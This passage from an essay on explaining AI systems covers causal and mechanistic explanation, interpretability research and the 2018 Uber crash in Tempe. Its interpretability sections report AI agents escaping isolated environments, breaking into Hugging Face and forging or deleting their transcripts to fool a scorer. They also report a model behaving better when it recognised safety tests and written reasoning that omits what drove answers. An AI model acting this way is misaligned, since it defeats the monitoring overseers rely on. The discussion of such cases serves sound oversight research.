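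Graff argues that neither of the main philosophical views of reason explanations fits these methods. One view is that such an explanation identifies the states that caused or disposed someone to act. But a person whose reason is the snow takes it to count in favour of the answer "wolf", and it isn't clear how a network's internal states could amount to that attitude. The other view is that a reason explanation shows why a decision looked right to the person who made it. Whoever gives the explanation should then be able to answer further questions, such as why that person thought snow was relevant. She might have thought, for example, that wolves live in cold places. Graff holds that black-box models don't have the recognisable beliefs and concerns that such answers require. Graff prefers to treat the results as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too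 much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* contains a different objection to the comparison with people. People who give a reason for a decision then regulate their conduct to fit it. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of a short credit history, she knows her colleagues can complain if she approves the next applicant with an equally short one. An explanation tool that reports the same factor does nothing to make the lender's system consistent.

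Zerilli could reply that an explanation that fails to predict the next decision isn't good enough anyway. That reply works if someone has checked the explanation against other decisions. But Zerilli concedes that an explanation of one decision may hold only for similar cases, and an applicant who receives it usually can't find out which cases it covers.

Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems, unlike a parole officer who may have a secret connection to a prisoner, have no ulterior motives and aren't sophisticated enough to deceive. This is reasonable for the systems Zerilli had in mind, such as a network that sorts prisoners by risk. It isn't safe for language models that work as agents, because they can give false accounts of what they have done.

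Zerilli also accepts explanations that don't match a system's internal logic. Suppose an explanation tool attributes a prisoner's high-risk score to race, although the model used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Zerilli considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It could alert an auditor to discrimination, but it would be a poor answer to someone like CK, who is entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data.

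For the wolf photographs, the dispute has little effect on whether to trust the classifier, since a causal explanation would also cite the snow. It has more effect on what a user asks next. If she hears that snow was the network's reason, she may expect the network to be able to defend that reason. Saying that the snow led the network to answer "wolf" doesn't create that expectation, and she can ask the people who chose the photographs why snow should count.

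## Explaining by the internal steps that produced the behaviour

A user who learns that snow led the classifier to answer "wolf" knows enough to stop trusting it. An engineer who has to repair it also needs a causal-process explanation of which parts of the network respond to snow and how their activity leads to the answer. Wesley Salmon, in a theory he set out in full in 1984, tried to define what makes a series of events a causal process rather than a mere sequence.

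### Processes that carry a mark

For Salmon, a causal process can carry a mark from one place to another. When a lamp turns in the middle of a round hall, its beam is a causal process, but the spot of light that runs round the wall is not. If someone holds red glass in front of the lamp, the beam turns red at the glass and stays red all the way to the wall. If she holds the glass against the wall instead, the spot turns red as it crosses the glass and then white again. The spot can't carry the mark because its position depends on the lamp, not on where the spot was a moment earlier.

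The spot can even move faster than light. If the lamp turns once a second and the wall is 50,000 km away, the spot covers 2π × 50,000 km, or about 314,000 km, every second, while light covers about 300,000 km. This is physically possible only because the spot carries nothing round the wall.

A programmer can mark a process in a program by changing one reading to an unusual number, such as 6.913, and checking which later values change. The marks show where information goes, but not whether it matters when it arrives. Christopher Hitchcock used a game of billiards to make this objection to Salmon. The cue leaves blue chalk on the white ball, which leaves some of it on the black ball when they collide. The chalk travels along the same path as the momentum, but only the momentum explains why the black ball rolls into the pocket. Salmon's own example of John Jones, a man who takes birth control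 pills and doesn't become pregnant, raises the same problem. The pills release chemicals into his blood, so a causal process connects them to him, but they don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

Absences are also a problem for the theory. If a gardener goes on holiday and the plants die, we say they died because nobody watered them, but nothing travelled from the gardener to the plants. Similarly, the delivery robot stopped for the bin partly because its software doesn't correct for a tilted sensor, and a missing correction can't carry a mark.

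Many machines work by removing something that was holding back an effect. Suppose the robot has a spring-loaded brake that an electric current holds open. To stop the robot, the software cuts the current and the spring closes the brake, so the software sends nothing to the brake. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that some guns work in a similar way, because the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. People still say that pulling the trigger causes the shot.

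Salmon later stopped using marks to define causal processes and, following Phil Dowe, defined them by conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. This definition still doesn't solve the problem of the chalk, which also has momentum, or of the missing correction, which has none.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Many philosophers now explain things by describing mechanisms. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce some result. The organisation is essential, so swapping two wheels in a clock will probably stop it, whereas a heap of sand weighs the same however its grains are arranged.

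Craver later proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. The chalk fails this test because wiping it off doesn't change the shot. This answer to Hitchcock's objection uses Woodward's idea of an intervention, so it brings difference-making into an account of processes. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that nobody can change what the whole does without changing some of its parts, so the two halves of the test aren't independent experiments. Engineers can still use both halves by making a robot brake to see which components become active, then disabling those components one at a time to see whether it still brakes.

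Describing a mechanism also helps explain how some absences have effects. Someone who knows that roots take up water and pass it to the leaves can see what the plants were missing and why it mattered. But the gardener's neighbours didn't water the plants either, and we don't blame them, because watering wasn't their job. The robot's software likewise has no correction for thousands of things that could go wrong. The missing tilt correction belongs in the explanation if the designers required either a level sensor or a correction. A causal-process explanation of a fault therefore depends on some record of how the system is supposed to work, which is the subject of functional explanation.

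People can ask how a mechanism works or how it came to exist. For a learned model, answering these questions takes different evidence. An engineer can inspect the finished network without knowing how it was trained, and may still not understand it after learning everything about the training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares developing such a system to growing a plant. The developers set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that emerges.

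### The records an engineer needs

| What developers should supply | What an engineer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Which parts the system has, and which parts pass information to which |
| Parameters of the exact version involved | What each part does with the information it receives |
| Training data and methods | Why a model behaves as it does, for instance because few of its training videos showed people sitting |
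| Adjustments after training | Whether a later change, such as a new threshold, introduced the behaviour |
| Logs | What the inputs and internal values were on this occasion |
| Hardware details | Whether the sensors, wiring and chips worked as the software assumes |

This is far more than a user or an affected person would get, but engineers also know more. Zhou and Danks point out that engineers already share technical knowledge, so an explanation can focus on what is distinctive about the system. They also recommend telling engineers about hardware limits that had no effect on the behaviour, because these may restrict which repairs are possible. Without this information, a technician might plan to move a sensor to a place where it would block a headlamp.

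Hardware can affect a system's behaviour even when nothing is broken. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute slightly different scores for a language model's possible next words. If two words are almost tied, the difference may decide which one the model writes, and that word may affect the rest of its answer.

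### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose the delivery robot's height sensor sits 0.5 m above the ground and measures the angle up to the top of an object, while a separate range finder measures the distance. A bent bracket tilts the sensor 4.6 degrees downward, so every angle it measures is 4.6 degrees too high. The technician has the log for the moment the robot stopped.

| Step | Value in the log | Value with a level sensor |
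|---|---|---|
| The sensor measures the angle to the top of the bin | 6.9° | 2.3° |
| The range finder measures the distance | 5 m | 5 m |
| The software calculates the height as 0.5 + 5 × tan(angle) | 1.1 m | 0.7 m |
| The software calculates the time to reach the bin, 5 ÷ 2 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| The software applies the stopping rule | Stop | Steer round |
| The software sets the current that holds the brake open | Off | On |

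The spring then closes the brake, and the software keeps the current off until the object has gone.

Nothing in the log looks wrong. Each value follows correctly from the ones before it, and a 1.1 m bin in front of a level sensor would have produced the same entries. The technician finds the fault by measuring the bin and comparing the result with the log. The bin is 0.7 m tall, so its top is 0.2 m above the sensor, and the angle at 5 m should have been 2.3 degrees. The log has 6.9 degrees, so the error was already there at the first step.

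This rules out the other possible causes. A programming error that added 8 cm per metre would have left the angle correct and the height wrong. A deliberate safety margin would have left both correct and changed the stopping rule. The technician puts a spirit level on the bracket, finds the tilt and straightens it. When she puts the bin back in the same place, the sensor measures 2.3 degrees and the robot steers round it.

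She could not have learned what to straighten from a difference-making explanation or a functional one. The difference-making explanation would be the same for the tilt, the programming error and the margin, and the functional one shows only that something is broken.

### What logs leave out

Logs work well for systems built from separate parts, because each part passes a result with a known meaning to the next. Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, could use recorded data from a self-driving test car in this way. But a log contains only what its designers chose to keep. If the delivery robot had stored the calculated height and discarded the angle, the technician would have needed further tests to tell the tilted sensor from the programming error.

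Timing errors can also make a log misleading. If the clocks of the height sensor and the range finder differ by 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m between two measurements that appear simultaneous there.

In a learned model such as a neural network, developers can record every internal number as the model runs, but the numbers have no labels. A neuron is a small unit that combines the numbers it receives into one new number, its activation. The record might give the activation of neuron 2760 in layer 28, but the engineer still has to find out what that neuron does.

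### Changing a learned model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to identify the internal steps behind a network's behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as turning the computations a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The simplest approach is to collect the texts that make a neuron most active and look for a common theme. This shows what the neuron's activity correlates with, but not what effects it has.

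In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, neuron 2760 in layer 28 makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what the neuron contributes to the output. The neuron becomes active in seemingly unrelated texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John, and "John" is the right name in both. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

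Researchers test whether an internal state has the role it seems to have by changing it. They might give a model two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record its internal states for both. They then run the first sentence again, but overwrite one internal state with the value recorded from the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state was carrying information about which building the sentence mentioned. They can map the route this information takes by repeating the test at other places in the network. The copied value works like one of Salmon's marks, and overwriting the state is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

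The change can also be much coarser. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between texts that involved testing and similar texts that did not, then suppressed that difference while rerunning the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often, which was good evidence that recognising a test affected its behaviour, although nobody had traced all the steps in between.

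A failed experiment of this kind is harder to interpret than a successful one. If switching off a neuron has no effect, the neuron may be irrelevant, or another may have taken over, just as Billy's rock would have broken the window if Suzy's hadn't. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer could still make sense of them. Switching off a neuron can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, in which case the result shows little about how the network normally works.

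### Are single neurons intelligible?

For years most researchers believed that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks need to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained other models to separate the concepts, and studied those models' output instead of the neurons.

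In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view rested on misread evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In one open language model, preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and accepts that the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to anyone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

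In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more direct tests. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another open model each time it ran, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would become active in a given passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so the task was easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. A small average rise in loss also doesn't show that the weak activations are unimportant in the rare case that someone needs to explain.

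Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in November by a different method. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the network.

### Why a system of intelligible parts can still be unintelligible

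Zhou and Danks warned in 2020 that people may understand every part of a system and still not understand how the parts affect one another. Even the delivery robot could behave in a way that is hard to foresee from its rules. Suppose the developers had left out the instruction to keep the brake closed until the object has gone. The robot brakes for the bin 5 m ahead, but once it slows below about 1.67 m/s, the stopping rule no longer applies. The brake opens, the robot speeds up, and the rule applies again.

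The robot would therefore approach the bin in jerks, at a speed of about a third of the remaining distance per second. After about four seconds it would be 1.25 m away, and at that distance even the tilted sensor would measure the bin as low enough to steer round. The stopping rule, the speed control and the tilt are each easy to understand, but someone who read about them separately would hardly expect the robot to lurch towards the bin and then drive round it.

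A language model has far too many parts for a person to work out how they all interact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, a word or piece of a word. In a model with 40 layers, that would leave 12,800 active neurons per token, and 1.28 million for an answer of 100 tokens. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. If that trend continues, a complete account of any one answer may get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

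Researchers can shorten the account by summarising, but they lose detail. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's internal activity over a whole reply before looking for concepts in it. In one example, a model answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). Analysing the reply token by token mostly turned up concepts such as digits and arithmetic, whereas averaging turned up a concept for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged descriptions 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply from ten only 74% of the time using those descriptions, and 95% of the time using the token-by-token ones.

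### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Asking a model why it gave an answer is easier than tracing its internal steps, but the reply need not describe those steps, because it is also text the model has learned to produce. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

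Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to count this text, the chain of thought, as part of the process, because the model takes it back in as input as it continues. An engineer can test a step by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. But the text can leave out things that affected the answer. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time.

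Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models can also tamper with the record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, together with a message board. The agents had researched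 how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can raise an alarm even when it doesn't reliably explain why something happened. OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring this reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry complains that METR's 91-page report doesn't mention the model's internal activity, though he accepts that tools for reading such a long and complicated episode are still at an early stage.

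### Interpretability in December 2026

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December, describes a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led them to do it.

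Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems and measure progress on them. Both teams still look inside models, but a complete causal-process explanation is no longer their main goal. This supports Zhou and Danks's view that an explanation has to serve a purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a model recognised a test doesn't need to understand how the model does arithmetic.

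One of the more successful approaches is to translate internal activity into words. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activity, and has also found what it calls a mental workspace containing thoughts that don't appear in Claude's output. Separately, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. According to Lindsey, translation tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses on its deployed models, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Like self-reports, their translations may be fluent but wrong. Users should check a translation by changing the internal state it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

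Neurons have also proved useful for finding faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor discover behaviours that the training had hidden. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An engineer who only asked the model questions might have thought the knowledge was gone.

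It isn't clear how long any of these methods will keep working. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Do only engineers need the inner workings?

In autumn 2026, leading AI companies began giving outsiders much of the information that Zhou and Danks think only engineers need.

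On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish their conclusions. In November, the evaluator Apollo Research announced a first pilot of a similar arrangement with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the arrangement as independent evaluators working inside the developer and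 testing its safety claims.

Earlier evaluators had much less evidence to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge only the evidence Anthropic had chosen to include. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, but it removed nothing from their review.

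In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But access to extensive unpublished data gave METR grounds to question one of the company's conclusions, and the evaluators thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The public can't check this reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers are in much the same position as CK would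 be if a court examined a scoring formula on her behalf. They learn what someone with access concluded and must decide whether to trust that person.

Under Zhou and Danks's definition, METR's evaluators are engineers when they want to understand a system's inner workings, even though they neither build nor repair it. The claim that only engineers need such information is then true, but less useful to a company that wants to keep its secrets, because those engineers may include outsiders whose job is to question what the company says.

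The investigation at OpenAI bears more directly on this point than most of METR's autumn work, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR and Redwood Research wanted to know what the agents had done and why, so they needed a causal-process explanation. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. So nobody could repeat the agents' decisions, alter an internal state and see what changed. A developer that wants to explain an incident has to keep the exact version of the model in working order, along with the inputs it received.

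## One fatal crash, and whether one explanation could serve everyone

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had kept the car's sensor data, which it replayed for investigators, and it later simulated the crash with different software. Few failures of autonomous systems have both such a detailed record of what happened and so much evidence about what would have prevented them.

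### The last six seconds

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own system, which did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the car was going about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit.

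The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), begins when the system detected Herzberg, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
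|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Would travel along the next lane |
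| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This need not have been fatal, because the system could also predict an object's movement from its earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. A single position can't show whether someone is moving. A person standing still 3 m from the car's lane is in no danger, but someone walking towards the lane at 1.5 m/s will be in it in two seconds.

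The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To predict that Herzberg would cross, it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian and keep that classification long enough to measure her movement.

By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22 m away from her. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow at a rate of:

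19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required harder braking than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

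The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported unusual events, but its records showed no such activity. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

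### What the public, the operator and the engineers could do

A difference-making explanation for the public might be that the car would probably not have killed Herzberg if the operator had been watching the road, or if Uber had left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Volvo tested the second claim by simulating 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

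People in Tempe couldn't switch the braking back on, but they could press the authorities to act. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The city replaced a decorative brick path that had looked like a walkway across the central reservation with rocks. A pedestrian who learned that the software didn't expect people to cross away from a crosswalk could choose to use one. But neither Volvo's simulation nor Uber's tested whether the old software would have stopped for Herzberg at a crosswalk, so nobody should have promised pedestrians that using one would keep them safe.

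News reports had to simplify the findings. KPBS (2019), a Californian broadcaster, reported that the car's braking system "was not designed to avoid an imminent collision". This is too broad, because the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² when that was enough to prevent a crash. Uber had ruled out hard braking only when a crash was unavoidable.

The operator needed a functional explanation, such as "This system drives on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but you have to handle emergencies. It doesn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks. If hard braking is needed, it first waits a second without warning you, so you can't rely on the alarm." An operator who knew this would have good reason to watch the road rather than wait for the alarm, which in Tempe came a fifth of a second before impact.

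Knowing the system's limits might not have been enough to keep the operator attentive. Uber had taught its operators about those limits and trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor and blamed automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

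Uber's managers could have made better use of the same functional explanation. If a system leaves emergencies to a person, someone has to make sure the person is watching. But about five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at footage from the camera facing the operator.

The engineers needed the causal-process explanation given by the timeline and the rules behind it. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. They removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and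 avoided her.

Because Uber had changed several things at once, this result doesn't show which change was enough. The delay alone probably wasn't decisive. The old software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. I calculate roughly that a car that started braking at once would still have hit her at about 35 mph under that limit, or about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. The software would have had to predict her path sooner to avoid hitting her.

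The NTSB's timeline doesn't explain what in the sensor data made the system switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". The engineers could make the car safer without knowing this, because the new software tracks a moving object however it classifies it.

### An investigation with no operator

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis after one of them drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The taxi had no operator responsible for watching the road. The regulator set out to examine how the taxis behaved around stopped school buses and how Waymo designed them to obey the laws on passing one. Answering the design question calls for a functional explanation that covers the whole fleet, whereas the Tempe investigators started from a single collision.

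Waymo said that the taxi in the Atlanta incident had approached from an angle at which the bus's flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. The company updated its software, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing its buses illegally, which suggested that Waymo had not yet found every cause. In January 2026 the agency that had investigated the Tempe crash opened its own inquiry into the cars in Austin.

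### Are all three really difference-making explanations?

Each explanation of the Tempe crash cites something that someone could have changed. Herzberg's route was an input to the system, the delay served a purpose that Uber had chosen, and the rule that discarded her earlier positions was an internal part of the system. Woodward's theory holds that explaining an event means saying what would have made a difference to it. If that is right, there may be only one kind of explanation, applied to different parts of a system and its history.

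Purposes are the hardest of these to fit in. If someone had rewritten Uber's design documents on the morning of the crash, the car would have behaved the same way. But the delay's purpose made a difference earlier, when Uber was deciding what to build. If the delay had done nothing to prevent needless emergency stops, Uber would presumably have left it out.

People seem to apply much the same test themselves. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* that Lombrozo and Carey found adults accepted a functional explanation of a feature only if they agreed that the thing would probably have lacked the feature if the feature hadn't had the effect cited in the explanation. Functional explanations therefore make a causal claim about how the thing came to be as it is.

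Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld still think that understanding a thing's function differs from understanding its mechanism. They borrow an illustration from William James, in which iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a wall goes up, the filings press against it while Romeo finds a way over. Someone who knows Romeo's goal can predict where he will end up without knowing his route, but the filings have no goal, so there is only their route to know.

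The two kinds of understanding also lead people to different conclusions about new cases. Lombrozo and Gwynne told participants about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern was caused by a particular gene and attracted butterflies that helped pollinate it. They asked why narps were speckled. Participants who mentioned the butterflies were more likely than others to expect further details of the pattern in a different plant that attracted butterflies, and less likely to expect them in a plant with the same gene.

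The same split would matter after a crash. An engineer who understands the mechanism of Uber's delay will check every car that runs the same software, while a regulator who understands the delay's purpose will ask how other companies deal with false alarms, even if their software has nothing in common with Uber's.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident that functional and mechanistic understanding are about different things, but more tentative about whether they also relate the mind to the world in different ways. One reason they think they might is that a function supplies a standard for judgment. If we know that Uber's delay was meant to prevent needless braking, we can ask whether it did so well, and whether that was a good aim from a pedestrian's point of view. A list of the steps the software took doesn't supply such a standard. They also suggest that people will accept a functional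 explanation if they know that some suitable process exists, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to get the actual process right. Nobody had tested these ideas when they wrote.

The need for a standard is a problem for the attempt to reduce all explanation to difference-making. An attentive operator, the Volvo's own brakes, Uber's later software or a different decision by Herzberg would each probably have prevented the death, so they are equal as difference-makers. Yet the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Anyone defending or disputing that order has to consider what each party was supposed to do, such as the operator's duty to watch the road and Uber's duty to make sure that she did.

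A defender of the reduction can reply that choosing which causes to mention is a separate task from explaining. This reply saves the theory but makes it less useful to someone who has to write an explanation, because a complete list of everything that would have saved Herzberg would be endless. Difference-making is a good test of whether a stated cause is real, but the writer can't use it to choose which real causes to state.

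In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) starts from Woodward's theory but concludes that there are several types of explanation and that none can replace the others. Diagnostic explanations identify the mechanisms behind a particular output, and expectation explanations describe how a model behaves in general. Explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. Role explanations concern whether anyone should use the model for this job at all. People can use each type to find a different place to intervene.

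Yao illustrates the need for more than one type of explanation with a patient who receives the wrong prescription. Whether the prescriber was qualified and whether a diagnostic instrument failed are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. The types still depend on one another, because an explanation that is clear to the patient is no good if it misidentifies what went wrong.

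This fits the Tempe crash better than a single notion, and in one respect better than Zhou and Danks's three. Yao compares explaining an AI system to investigating an air crash, where recovering the flight recorder is only the first step. Investigators also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations. In Tempe, Uber's decision to put one operator in each car and Arizona's decision to let companies test without applying for permission were part of the reason Herzberg died, but neither was an input to the system, its purpose or one of its internal steps. Zhou and Danks could add a notion like Yao's role explanation to their list.

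### Do the old theories of explanation apply to neural networks?

Some philosophers think that machine learning needs no new theory of explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher published the most developed version of this view in 2021. They argue that four existing accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to natural phenomena. These are Hempel's derivation from laws, his statistical version of it, Salmon's causal processes and the more recent account of mechanisms. Páez describes and rejects their view in *Axe the X in XAI*.

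Erasmus and colleagues base their case on the claim that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it gets. Suppose a law helps to explain an event, and someone replaces it with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it. The explanation becomes harder to understand, but the conclusion still follows from the premises. They say we can likewise explain why a network gave a picture a particular label by listing the picture's input values and every weight in the network, then deriving the label from them.

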